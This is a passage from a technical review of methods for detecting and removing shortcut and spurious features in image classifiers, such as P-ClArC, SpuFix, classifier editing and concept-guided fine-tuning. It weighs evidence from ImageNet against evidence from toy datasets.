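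DFR was at a clear disadvantage because Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images from the original training set, whereas DFR's developers recommend images that the network has not seen. For most datasets they used 32 images, which the network had usually memorised, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came second to CFKD. DFR's scores also differ between the two publications, rising from 73.3% in 2025 to 82.7% in 2026 on Follicles and falling from 77.5% to 73.1% on symmetric Blond.

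Delzer and Bender withheld extra images from DFR because they considered them an unfair advantage, but CFKD's oracle had learned from balanced data that was unavailable to the other methods. However, CFKD was the only method that did not receive group labels, and it can work even when a rare group is empty. The methods therefore had different kinds of help, and the main burden of using CFKD would be a human teacher's time.

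The small datasets also favoured CFKD, which creates new images for the rare groups. In 2025, Bender and colleagues varied the number of training images for Squares and Smiling. RR-ClArC and DFR improved faster than CFKD as the number grew, but still performed worse.

All the 2026 results come from ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The 2025 paper also tested UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, on symmetric Camelyon17. CFKD raised average group accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2% with only a linear head trained on UNI's representations, and from 67.9% to 70.6% with UNI itself fine-tuned. The gain with ResNet-18 was 23.4 points. The UNI test did not include P-ClArC or RR-ClArC.

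CFKD also depends heavily on its image generator. With three other methods of generating counterfactuals, it did not improve the Camelyon17 classifier. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) later introduced a generator that is up to 2,000 times faster and edits one learned feature at a time. They used it to correct a classifier that relied partly on railway tracks to tell freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet. Average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This gain was much smaller than on most of the small datasets, but the classifier was already accurate.

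## Tests on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs and 50 validation photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. Its shortcuts were not added deliberately, and no labels identify the photographs that contain them. Researchers therefore have to find a shortcut before they can remove it, and then need a way to tell whether the removal worked. Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide. Anders and colleagues point out that successful removal should lower the measured accuracy where the validation photographs share the shortcut. A correction that merely damages the network would also lower it.

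### Finding the shortcuts

In 2020, Anders and colleagues searched ImageNet for shortcuts used by VGG-16. They clustered the network's heatmaps class by class with an extended version of SpRAy. Because inspecting the heatmaps of all 1,000 classes is impractical, they scored each class by how cleanly its clusters separate and inspected the highest-scoring classes first.

The researchers checked the score by looking for suspicious features in the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest-ranked and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had such a feature. Among the others it was little better than guessing, and even a very low score did not guarantee that a class had no suspicious features.

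The search found several candidates. Many "carton" pictures had Chinese characters across the middle, and some had an Alibaba watermark in the bottom right corner. The "garbage truck" class had a watermark in the bottom left. Pictures of stoles often showed the head of a mannequin, and some had rounded corners. Pictures of jigsaw puzzles showed the outlines of the pieces.

### Pasting artifacts onto every image

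Anders and colleagues first tried A-ClArC, which adds the artifact to training images of all classes and continues training. They used 100 of ImageNet's classes and cut the artifacts to be added from images that already contained them. For each artifact, they compared the result with a baseline network given the same extra training on unmodified images. They tested both networks on the ordinary validation images and on copies that all contained the artifact.

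A-ClArC helped most clearly with the Chinese characters and the jigsaw pattern. When every image had the jigsaw pattern, the baseline's accuracy fell sharply, and A-ClArC brought it back to about 50%. The gain for mannequin heads was slight. The garbage-truck watermark barely affected either network, so there was little to correct, even though the heatmaps had marked it as important. The Alibaba watermark also had little effect, perhaps because it appears in many classes and so is weak evidence for any one of them.

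The jigsaw result is hard to count as a success. Anders and colleagues note that in many puzzle pictures, only the jigsaw pattern defines the class. A photograph of a panda cut into interlocking pieces is a picture of a jigsaw puzzle, so a network that ignores the pieces has lost a valid cue. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not visibly fall, but puzzles were one class in 100, so misclassifying all of them would have lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

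The carton result is more convincing, but it shows only that the characters no longer disrupt the classification of pictures of other things. Accuracy over 100 classes cannot show whether the network also got better at recognising cartons without the characters. Li and colleagues later measured ResNet-50's difficulty with such cartons.

### Testing a correction with its own direction

Mannequin heads vary too much to paste convincingly onto other pictures. For such features, Anders and colleagues instead added the artifact inside the network by mixing its CAV into the representation of every validation image, then used the same CAV for the correction.

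This makes the test circular, like their similar test on coloured digits. If v is a CAV of length 1 and h is the P-ClArC projection, adding any multiple of v to a representation x makes no difference to the output, whatever v represents:

h(x + cv) = (I − vvᵀ)x + c(v − v) + vvᵀz = h(x)

In the actual test, the recovery may not be exact, because the researchers mixed the representation and the CAV in equal parts, which also weakens everything else in the representation.

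The test's circularity makes the results less impressive than they look. Scores were scaled so that each image's largest score is 1. For "stole" at an intermediate layer, the correct class averaged 0.91 and "stole" averaged 0.11. Mixing in the CAV changed these averages to 0.48 and 0.53, and P-ClArC brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11.

Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this recovery is not sufficient evidence, so they add other checks. Mixing in the CAV raised the score of the affected class relative to the correct one, so the direction was at least related to that class. P-ClArC also changed the average scores on unmodified images by at most 0.03. Neither result shows whether the CAV represents the mannequin head or the stole, so they used heatmaps for that. At a deep layer, the CAV's heatmap lay almost entirely on the head, and the corrected network relied less on the head. But Dreyer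 and colleagues later found that CAVs pointing in the wrong direction can also produce sensible heatmaps.

The heatmaps showed two failures. In the first, A-ClArC with a CAV greatly improved accuracy in the circular test for a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, a kind of wind instrument, but the network still used at least part of the pattern. The second involved rounded corners on pictures of stoles. All the examples showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the CAV could not separate the corners from the garment. Projecting out the CAV at a deep layer made the network rely less on the stole and more on the corners.

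Anders and colleagues did not expect P-ClArC to make the classifier generalise better, because the remaining layers never learn to use other features. They recommend it for estimating how well a network performs without the shortcut. Their ImageNet experiments show that VGG-16 responds to these artifacts, but provide little evidence that projection removes a naturally occurring one.

### Splitting a class score into parts

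In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues tested natural shortcuts without adding anything to an image. They collected real photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. If the network still classifies the photograph as "hummingbird", the feeder alone is enough to trigger the class.

To find such features, they split each class score into parts. Before the final layer adds up the score for class k, it multiplies each number in the representation by a weight. Let u be the list of these products, and ū its average over the training images of class k. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which u varies most within the class. The score then equals a constant plus one contribution from each direction:

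score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × vₗᵀ(u − ū)

Suppose u has two entries that average 3 and 1, and the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). An image with u = (4, 5) differs from the average by (1, 4). The first direction contributes 1.4 × 3.8 = 5.32 and the second 0.2 × (−1.6) = −0.32. These add up to 5, the amount by which the image's score exceeds the class average.

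Because the directions capture variation within a class, they tend to pick out subgroups, such as hummingbirds at feeders. Feeders appear in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and parts of feeders in another 15%. In an earlier search, other researchers examined single neurons instead and missed the feeder.

Neuhaus and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. In such a network, changing a plain grey image to increase one contribution produces a recognisable picture of the feature, whereas an ordinary network would produce noise. For each class, they kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to that class most confidently. A person then looked at each component's generated picture, the five training images with the highest contribution, and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After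 a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 230 classes remained.

Some of these features cause the network to assign a class to pictures that belong to none, such as labeling graffiti "freight car" or eucalyptus leaves "koala". Others cause it to mislabel pictures that belong to another class. Water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so the network labels many fountains "fireboat".

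### Spurious ImageNet

The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of the components with 75 photographs each. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by each component's contribution α. They kept a highly ranked picture if two people agreed that it showed the feature without the object, and if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers still predicted the class.

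The tests measure reliance on a feature by the AUROC, which for hummingbirds is the chance that a random validation picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random picture from the dataset. A classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1. The mean AUC is the average over the 100 classes. At a mean AUC of 0.80, the picture without the object gets the higher probability in about one comparison in five.

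The dataset contains only pictures that at least two of the four classifiers had already misclassified, so it does not show how often classifiers mistake feeders in general for hummingbirds. It also makes those four look weaker, relative to other classifiers, than they are. It is still much better evidence than the circular test, because the photographs are real and people confirmed what they show.

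### Removing the contribution with SpuFix

Once someone has marked a component as spurious, SpuFix subtracts its contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

new score = old score − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

The sum runs over the spurious components of that class. One photograph of a feeder without a hummingbird had a "hummingbird" probability of 94% and a feeder contribution of 5.7. Subtracting 5.7 divides the odds by about 300, which lowers the probability to roughly 5% if no other score changes.

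SpuFix resembles P-ClArC but is more selective. P-ClArC sets the representation's component along a direction to a fixed value, which can raise or lower the score of every class. SpuFix changes only the score of the class for which someone judged the feature spurious, and can only lower it. Water jets can therefore stop counting towards "fireboat" and still count towards "fountain". SpuFix measures the feature against its average over all the class's training images, including those that contain it, so an average amount of the feature still affects the score.

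Using SpuFix on another classifier requires finding the matching directions in it. Neuhaus and colleagues run the class's training images through both networks and find the direction in the new network that has the highest covariance with α. This direction is in effect a pattern-based CAV computed within one class, with the graded value α in place of a yes-or-no label. The method needs no new labels or retraining.

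The table shows results for some of the classifiers. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and LAION-2B is a collection of captioned web images.

| Classifier | Earlier training on | Accuracy before / after | Mean AUC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | none | 57.4% / 56.8% | 0.630 / 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% / 84.8% | 0.803 / 0.819 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% / 81.1% | 0.850 / 0.859 |
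| VOLO-D5 | none | 87.1% / 87.1% | 0.882 / 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% / 87.0% | 0.910 / 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% / 85.9% | 0.917 / 0.925 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k | 88.6% / 88.6% | 0.921 / 0.927 |
| CLIP ViT-L | LAION-2B | 88.2% / 88.2% | 0.912 / 0.914 |

For the network in which the researchers had found the components, SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect mean AUC and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the lost accuracy had been undeserved, since in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the object is often missing from the cropped validation picture and the network had been classifying the picture by its surroundings.

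SpuFix helped every other classifier in the table, but usually by much less than it helped the robust ResNet-50. It closed 21% of the gap for VOLO-D5, 8% for ConvNeXt-L without earlier training and 2% for CLIP. The robust ResNet-50 gained so much partly because Neuhaus and colleagues selected the test pictures by their high α in that network, and SpuFix subtracts α there. A component matched by covariance in another network may capture only part of what that network uses.

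Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset improved scores more than SpuFix did, raising ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910 and ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.917. A plausible reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network has to learn to tell them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. The classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" were still strongly affected by spurious features.

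### Rewriting how a layer treats a concept

An alternative to removing a concept is to make the network treat it as something harmless. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues did this in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), using one example to change the weights of a single layer.

They took a photograph of a police van, marked the road and replaced it with snow texture. They then changed the layer so that its output for the snow matched its earlier output for the road. The layers after it received the same signal as if the van stood on asphalt. The method adds a correction to the layer's weight matrix W:

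W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the layer's inputs at the snowy positions, and C describes how the components of its inputs vary together in other images. The vector C⁻¹d measures how much snow an input seems to contain, much as the filter in LEACE measures a concept. Multiplying by C⁻¹ adjusts for the usual variation, which helps limit the edit's effect on other inputs. The vector Λ, which the method fits to the example, determines what the layer outputs instead.

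Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit in VGG-16 on real photographs of vehicles and road scenes in snow, such as school buses, fire engines and traffic lights. The edit used an example from one class but raised accuracy in several others. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. On the 246 ImageNet validation pictures that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer pictures classified correctly.

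Snow was an unfamiliar background in this test, not a misleading cue that the network had learned from biased data. A second test came closer to suppressing a shortcut. CLIP labels many household objects "iPod" when they have a piece of paper with that word stuck to them. Editing the network to treat the word as a blank area fixed every error, but the test had only six photographs.

In a larger test, the researchers used segmentation models to find concepts such as wheels or grass in ImageNet and in Places, a dataset of scenes. They changed the texture of these concepts automatically, for example to make wheels look wooden, and counted the mistakes this caused on images the network had classified correctly. Editing the network with three example pairs from one class often corrected more than a fifth of the mistakes in other classes. Fine-tuning corrected mistakes in the class that supplied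 the examples, but in other classes it usually caused more mistakes than it fixed.

This evaluation required more than three examples. The researchers chose the layer and other settings using a validation set made of 30% of the remaining altered images, including images from the other classes, and considered only settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25 points. For the snow test, they reused the settings from this larger study, so one example was enough after the tuning had been done.

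The altered images also show which backgrounds a network uses. Changing the grass lowered VGG-16's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% and made no difference for collies. A general edit that suppressed grass would therefore affect some classes far more than others.

### How training changes a transformer's reliance

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) looked for reliance on spurious cues in three ViT-B/16 vision transformers that were trained differently. The first learned from labels. The second, DINO, learned without labels by matching the output of a second copy of itself. The third, MAE, learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

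ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches. Kang and colleagues left out one patch at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. A transformer accepts any number of patches, so they could remove a patch instead of painting over it, which could itself have affected the prediction. They then divided the largest drop caused by removing a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop caused by removing one inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

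They excluded 11,221 validation images whose boxes covered almost the whole picture. On the 26,317 remaining images that all three networks classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. Comparing average drops instead of the largest ones gave the same order, with ratios of 0.54, 0.61 and 0.33. On images that at least one network got wrong, the differences were much smaller, with ratios of 0.94, 0.84 and 0.83.

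DINO's lower ratio suggests that the choice of training method can reduce reliance on surroundings even without a correction. But the comparison includes only one network per method, so the result may not hold for the methods in general.

The box is also a rough stand-in for the object. Among the correctly classified images, the same three classes, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", had the highest ratios in all three networks. These objects are tiny, and the network may have had little evidence besides the keyboard or the players. In some pictures of rapeseed, the box marks only a few plants in a whole field, so valid evidence from the other plants counts as outside the object. The opposite error is also possible, because characters printed across a carton lie inside the box and count as part of the carton. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that many patches share,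 such as a blue sky.

The method found watermarks that strongly affected predictions. It detects shortcuts, but Kang and colleagues did not try to remove any.

### Concepts that flip a fine-tuned CLIP

A classifier's weights can reveal a shortcut even if no validation image exposes it. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues use this in a method called BEE, described in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. They start with CLIP and set each ImageNet class's initial weights to the text vector of the class name. After training changes these weights, BEE compares them with CLIP's vectors for other phrases.

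BEE collects phrases from automatic captions of the training images and uses a language model to discard those related to the classes. For each class, it then ranks the remaining phrases by how much closer they are to that class's weights than to the weights of the class they least resemble. For "fire truck", it found "firemen".

To test three of these concepts, Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the concept, then checked the pictures by hand. The table shows how often the fine-tuned CLIP recognised the animal, and how often it predicted the class associated with the concept when the concept was present.

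| Animal | Added concept | Recognised alone | Recognised with concept | Associated class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The network never predicted these associated classes for pictures of the animals alone. The first row is strong evidence of a shortcut, because nearly all the errors were "fire truck" although no picture showed one. In the other two rows, the network assigned more than half of the pictures to neither the animal nor the associated class. Adding people or food also makes a picture more crowded and may make the animal smaller, and a picture of the animal alone does not control for these changes. A better control would add an unrelated object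 of the same size.

Other networks trained on ImageNet made errors on the same pictures. When firefighters were present, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1% for ResNet-50, 55.9% for ViT-L/16 and 81.5% for Swin-B. Since these networks had not started from CLIP, Păduraru and colleagues infer that the association comes mainly from ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues had reached the same conclusion when features found in one network also caused errors in others. The three concepts are chosen examples and do not show how common such failures are. Păduraru and colleagues also propose a way to reduce reliance on the concepts, but they tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and a text dataset, not on ImageNet.

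### Steering the network towards object parts

Naming every spurious feature in ImageNet's 1,000 classes is laborious. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model to name useful features instead. The model lists each class's typical parts and the things that usually appear with it, such as wings and a long beak for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the training images. Fine-tuning then shifts the network's heatmap onto those regions.

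The method uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. Its loss is

L = 0.8 × (0.5 L_in + 1.2 L_out) + 0.2 L_class

Let r be the relevance of an image region in the heatmap, between 0 and 1. L_in is the average of −log r over the listed parts, so it is large if the network relies little on them. L_out is the average of −log(1 − r) everywhere else, so it penalises reliance on the background. L_class penalises changes to the class the network already predicts. The method treats everything outside the listed parts as unwanted, so nobody has to decide whether a particular watermark or feeder is spurious.

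The table gives accuracy for two transformers. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that standard networks misclassify. ObjectNet shows objects with varied backgrounds, positions and viewpoints, and ImageNet-R consists of artworks, cartoons and sculptures.

| Test set | ViT-B before / after | DINOv2 before / after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.5% / 82.6% | 83.2% / 83.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% / 26.1% | 17.5% / 27.9% |
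| ObjectNet | 35.1% / 42.3% | 36.8% / 43.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% / 36.7% | 35.2% / 38.0% |

Accuracy also improved on classes that did not appear in the 1,500 fine-tuning images. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the 500 classes used in fine-tuning and by 8.0 points for the others. On ObjectNet, the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points. The networks had therefore learned more than new details about those 500 classes.

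Penalising the background (L_out) mattered more than rewarding the parts (L_in) on ImageNet-A. In a separate set of runs with ViT-B, accuracy was 24.1% with the full loss, 19.1% without L_out and 24.1% without L_in. On ObjectNet, dropping either term lowered accuracy by less than one point. Elisha and colleagues also report that marking parts gives about two points higher accuracy on ImageNet-A than marking whole objects. That difference is hard to rely on, because different tables in the paper give ViT-B's ImageNet-A accuracy with the full method as 24.1%, 26.1% and 27.8%.

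These gains are large for so little data, but they do not show which shortcut the network stopped using. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet differ from ImageNet in several ways, and none of the tests uses images of a spurious feature without its object, like those in Spurious ImageNet. The paper also reports improved heatmaps, but these are weak evidence because the method trains the network to produce them.

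Another approach is to remove the suspect patches. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, sort images into two clusters by their representations and look for patches typical of only one cluster. A language model that accepts images describes these patches so that a person can judge whether they show a shortcut. The method then deletes similar patches from every new image and retrains the last layer on what remains. Unlike with a projection, later layers cannot recover any trace of what was removed, but the method would also delete any part of the object that lies in those patches.

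Kuhn and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for other tasks. Their test data include skin lesions with pasted bandages and X-rays of knees. Two clusters may suit a task with two classes and one dominant shortcut. On ImageNet, where a watermark may affect only some of the images in one of 1,000 classes, the search would probably have to run separately for each class, as it did for Anders and colleagues and for Neuhaus and colleagues.

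## How far toy results predict results on ImageNet

The tests on ImageNet give little direct evidence that projection removes a natural shortcut. The ClArC tests were partly circular, and SpuFix helped most networks only slightly. Anyone who wants to project a bird feeder or a watermark out of a large classifier must therefore rely mostly on results from toy datasets. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the two settings differ and whether each difference makes projection easier or harder.

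### What a toy test can establish

Because researchers control the shortcut in a toy dataset, they can check each step of a suppression method separately. They can compare an image's representations with and without the shortcut to check whether the CAV points in the right direction, run both versions through the corrected network to see whether the shortcut still affects the score, and use balanced groups to check whether the head can still do the task. If a method fails, they can usually find the faulty step. On ImageNet, the same failure might appear only as lower accuracy, which any of these faults could cause.

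Passing a toy test is weaker evidence, because a much cruder method might also pass. One example comes from research on text classifiers. Spurious human-interpretable feature trimming (SHIFT), a 2024 method, splits a language model's representations into many separate features. A person picks out the features unrelated to the task, and the method sets them to zero. The original test used biographies of nurses and professors in which gender and profession matched perfectly in the training data. SHIFT followed by retraining raised the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 63% to 93%, as high as training on unbiased data.

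Critics argued in 2025 that this task is too simple because gender shows mostly in single words such as "she". They deleted the gendered words from the training data and trained a new classifier, which reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. Overall accuracy was 86.5% at the layer originally used for SHIFT. They also got most of SHIFT's benefit by removing only ten features that respond to individual words. Worst-group accuracy was 72.3% after removing those ten, compared with 76% after removing all 55 features and 58.5% after removing the other 45.

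The critics concluded only that SHIFT can't be judged from this dataset. They acknowledged that later studies had found promising results on more complex datasets, but considered those settings fairly toy-like too. The equivalent for images is a grey patch that always sits in the same corner. Cropping the corner would remove the patch at least as well as a projection, so a fair test should include cropping as a baseline.

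### Whether the network has learned the task feature

A failure on a toy dataset can also mislead, because some toy tests are harder than the real problem. After suppression, the classifier head can use only the other features the network represents, and a small network trained from scratch on biased data may represent few others.

Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the class in 95% of the images. The network scored 99.2% on similar images and 0% in the worst group. Retraining the whole network on images with randomised shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer raised it to 19.0%. In a second experiment, on bird photographs containing two shortcuts, Alavi used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.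 Retraining its last layer was almost as good as retraining the whole network (95.7% against 98.2%).

Applying a projection just before a linear head is equivalent to changing the head's weights and leaving the representation as it is, so it has the same limit as last-layer retraining. It could fail on the first network and still work on the second. The two experiments also use different images and numbers of shortcuts, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference in results.

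Earlier experiments suggest why a task feature can be missing. For *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognise one of these features, then used linear classifiers to measure how well the representation encoded all three. Even before training, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training strengthened the feature the task required and weakened the others without erasing them.

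When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. They favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In some layers of AlexNet, training on images whose colour and shape both predicted every label even made shape harder to decode than in the untrained network.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required a nonlinear calculation. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. The hard feature could be decoded reliably from the network only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better at decoding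 it.

Planted shortcuts are often patches or colours, the kind of feature networks learn most easily. A toy classifier may therefore have learned less about the task feature than an ImageNet classifier would. A watermark cannot separate 1,000 classes, so a network trained on ImageNet has to learn a lot about objects. However, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* listed shortcuts in networks that are pretrained and then fine-tuned as an open problem in 2024.

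### Simple cues and complex ones

Projection works best when a concept shifts every representation in the same direction. A coloured patch comes closer to doing this than a natural background, which can be rocks in one picture and grass in another. Delzer and Bender had already found smaller gains from P-ClArC on complex features.

In their 2026 paper on faster counterfactuals, Bender and colleagues list results for a harder case, telling crocodiles from lizards in NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied natural settings. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC had each closed 56% of the gap to perfect average group accuracy on Squares. On NICO++, RR-ClArC closed 11% of the gap and P-ClArC widened it by 5%. Both tests used two classes and a ResNet-18, so the spurious feature is a plausible reason for the difference, as the researchers suggest.

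Projecting the spurious direction out of a frozen encoder's representation and training a new linear head closed 53% of the gap on Squares and 23% on CelebA with hair colour and gender. Counterfactual training closed 85% and 71%. The benefit of projection fell by more than half from Squares to the real faces in CelebA, and that of counterfactual training fell by about a sixth.

The Squares encoder made the test unusually favourable to projection. The researchers had trained it to predict the four quantities that generate each image, including background brightness, so that its representation would encode them linearly. CLIP, the encoder used for CelebA, had no such training. The researchers suspect that large pretrained networks spread a concept over several redundant directions, so that removing one leaves the others. These comparisons come from a single run.

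ImageNet shows a similar difference between simple and complex cues. Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a transparent Chinese watermark in the centre of every image. The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points (20 of the 50 images). The average predicted probability of "carton" across all classes rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the drop in accuracy probably has other causes, such as the watermark covering part of the object.

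The researchers then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered images. Adding watermarks to random training images reduced the accuracy lost to the watermark by 77%, from 25.4 to 5.8 points, and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing backgrounds reduced the accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds by only 10%, from 5.2 to 4.7 points. The watermark result is encouraging for late projection because a linear head on ResNet-50's existing representation can avoid most of the loss from the watermark. But this head was trained on many altered images, and fixing the value along one estimated direction might not work as well.

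Some methods may succeed on toy data only because the spurious cue is simple. Whitening helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* reports similar worst-group accuracy with and without it on the text dataset MultiNLI, possibly because the spurious features there are not the simplest ones.

### Imperfect labels and many classes

In a toy dataset, the labels that say which images contain the concept are exact. On ImageNet, they come from people or software and include mistakes. Suppose a share a of the images labelled as having the concept really have it, as do a share b of those labelled as lacking it. If the mistakes are unrelated to anything else in the pictures, the difference of means is

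(a − b)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the true means with and without the concept. The factor (a − b) shortens the vector without turning it, and P-ClArC rescales the vector to length 1 anyway. Random mistakes therefore do not bias the direction of a pattern-based CAV. They do make it noisier, because the difference between the means shrinks while the random variation between images does not. They also move the reference point to μ₋ + b(μ₊ − μ₋), so with b = 0.1 the projection gives every image a tenth of the concept's average effect.

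Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because collecting more images does not correct their effect. If annotators tend to miss watermarks on cluttered pictures, for example, the images labelled as watermarked will have plainer backgrounds than the rest, and the CAV will partly represent plainness.

ImageNet has the advantage of more examples. Almost 200 of the hummingbird training pictures show a whole feeder, while Delzer and Bender's smallest groups had eight images.

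A projection can cause errors in more ways when there are many classes, because it can shift each class's score by a different amount. With two classes, only the difference between the two shifts matters, but with ImageNet's 1,000, a correct prediction becomes wrong if any other class ends up with a higher score than the correct one. Many ImageNet classes, such as similar dog breeds, are also easy to confuse. The harm is harder to see in overall accuracy, since misclassifying every image in one class lowers ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with up to 50 in a balanced two-class test.

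### Several shortcuts at once

Most toy datasets have one planted shortcut, but an ImageNet photograph may contain several. Removing one can then cause errors that a single-shortcut test would never reveal. Alavi derives a rule for this in a simple linear model. Let s be the strength of the real evidence and sⱼ the strength of spurious feature j. The model classifies an image correctly if

s + (sum of sⱼ pointing to the right class) − (sum of sⱼ pointing to the wrong class) > 0

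Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and a second object 1.5. A country car with an urban background and a country object scores 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the model classifies it correctly. Removing the object's influence lowers the score to −1, and the model gets the picture wrong. If the object is urban too, removing its influence raises the score from −2.5 to −1, so the worst case improves even though another group gets worse.

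This theory is a rare case in which the same predictions were tested on simulated data, a toy image dataset and more realistic photographs. On the CIFAR-10 images with four shortcuts, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction. On the bird photographs with two shortcuts, 12 of 16 group accuracies changed consistently by at least one point, and all 12 changed in the predicted direction.

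Predictions of amounts were less accurate. Alavi calculated in advance what percentage of faulty training edits, meaning edits that changed the bird itself, the classifier could tolerate. The predicted limit was 10% if the edits covered only the background and 50% if they covered both shortcuts, but the actual limits were close to 3% and 21%. The calculation assumed that the classes were equally common, when only 21% of the birds belonged to the smaller class. Correcting for this afterwards gave the right figures.

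Shortcuts can also be harder to detect when there are several. In a version of the toy task with eight, changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class because the others outweighed it. Checking only for changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while checking for changes in the score found all eight shortcuts. When testing for shortcuts on ImageNet, it is therefore worth recording scores as well as predicted classes.

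Li and colleagues measured the same kind of trade-off on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. For each cue, they recorded the gap in accuracy between images distributed like the training set and images in which only that cue was misleading. Group DRO with labels for the background alone cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points but widened the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the object alone, it cut the object gap from 11.0 to 0.5 but widened the background gap from 15.4 to 31.4. With labels for both, it narrowed both gaps.

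Projection may cause a milder version of this problem. Group DRO retrains the network, which can learn to rely more on the unlabelled cue. Projection with a frozen head leaves the weights for other directions unchanged, so the classifier cannot learn to rely more on another cue, though it can still lose a helpful one. If the head is retrained after the projection, the classifier can again learn to rely more on another cue.

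### The same methods on UrbanCars and ImageNet

Li and colleagues ran several methods on both datasets, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost to misleading backgrounds. For ImageNet, the loss is the difference in accuracy on ImageNet-9 between images with backgrounds from the same class and images with backgrounds from random classes.

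| Method | UrbanCars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 5.19 |
| Mixup | 12.6 | 5.60 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 5.65 |
| Cutout | 15.8 | 5.35 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 5.85 |
| SD | 15.0 | 5.33 |
| LfF | 11.6 | 5.61 |
| DebiAN | 14.9 | 5.53 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 3.82 |

The first four methods after standard training alter or combine training images without targeting a particular shortcut. SD adds a general penalty during training, and LfF and DebiAN try to infer which images contain a shortcut. Five of these methods reduced the loss on UrbanCars, but none of the seven reduced it on ImageNet. Two other methods, JTT and EIIL, helped or hurt on UrbanCars depending on one setting, and both did worse than standard training on ImageNet.

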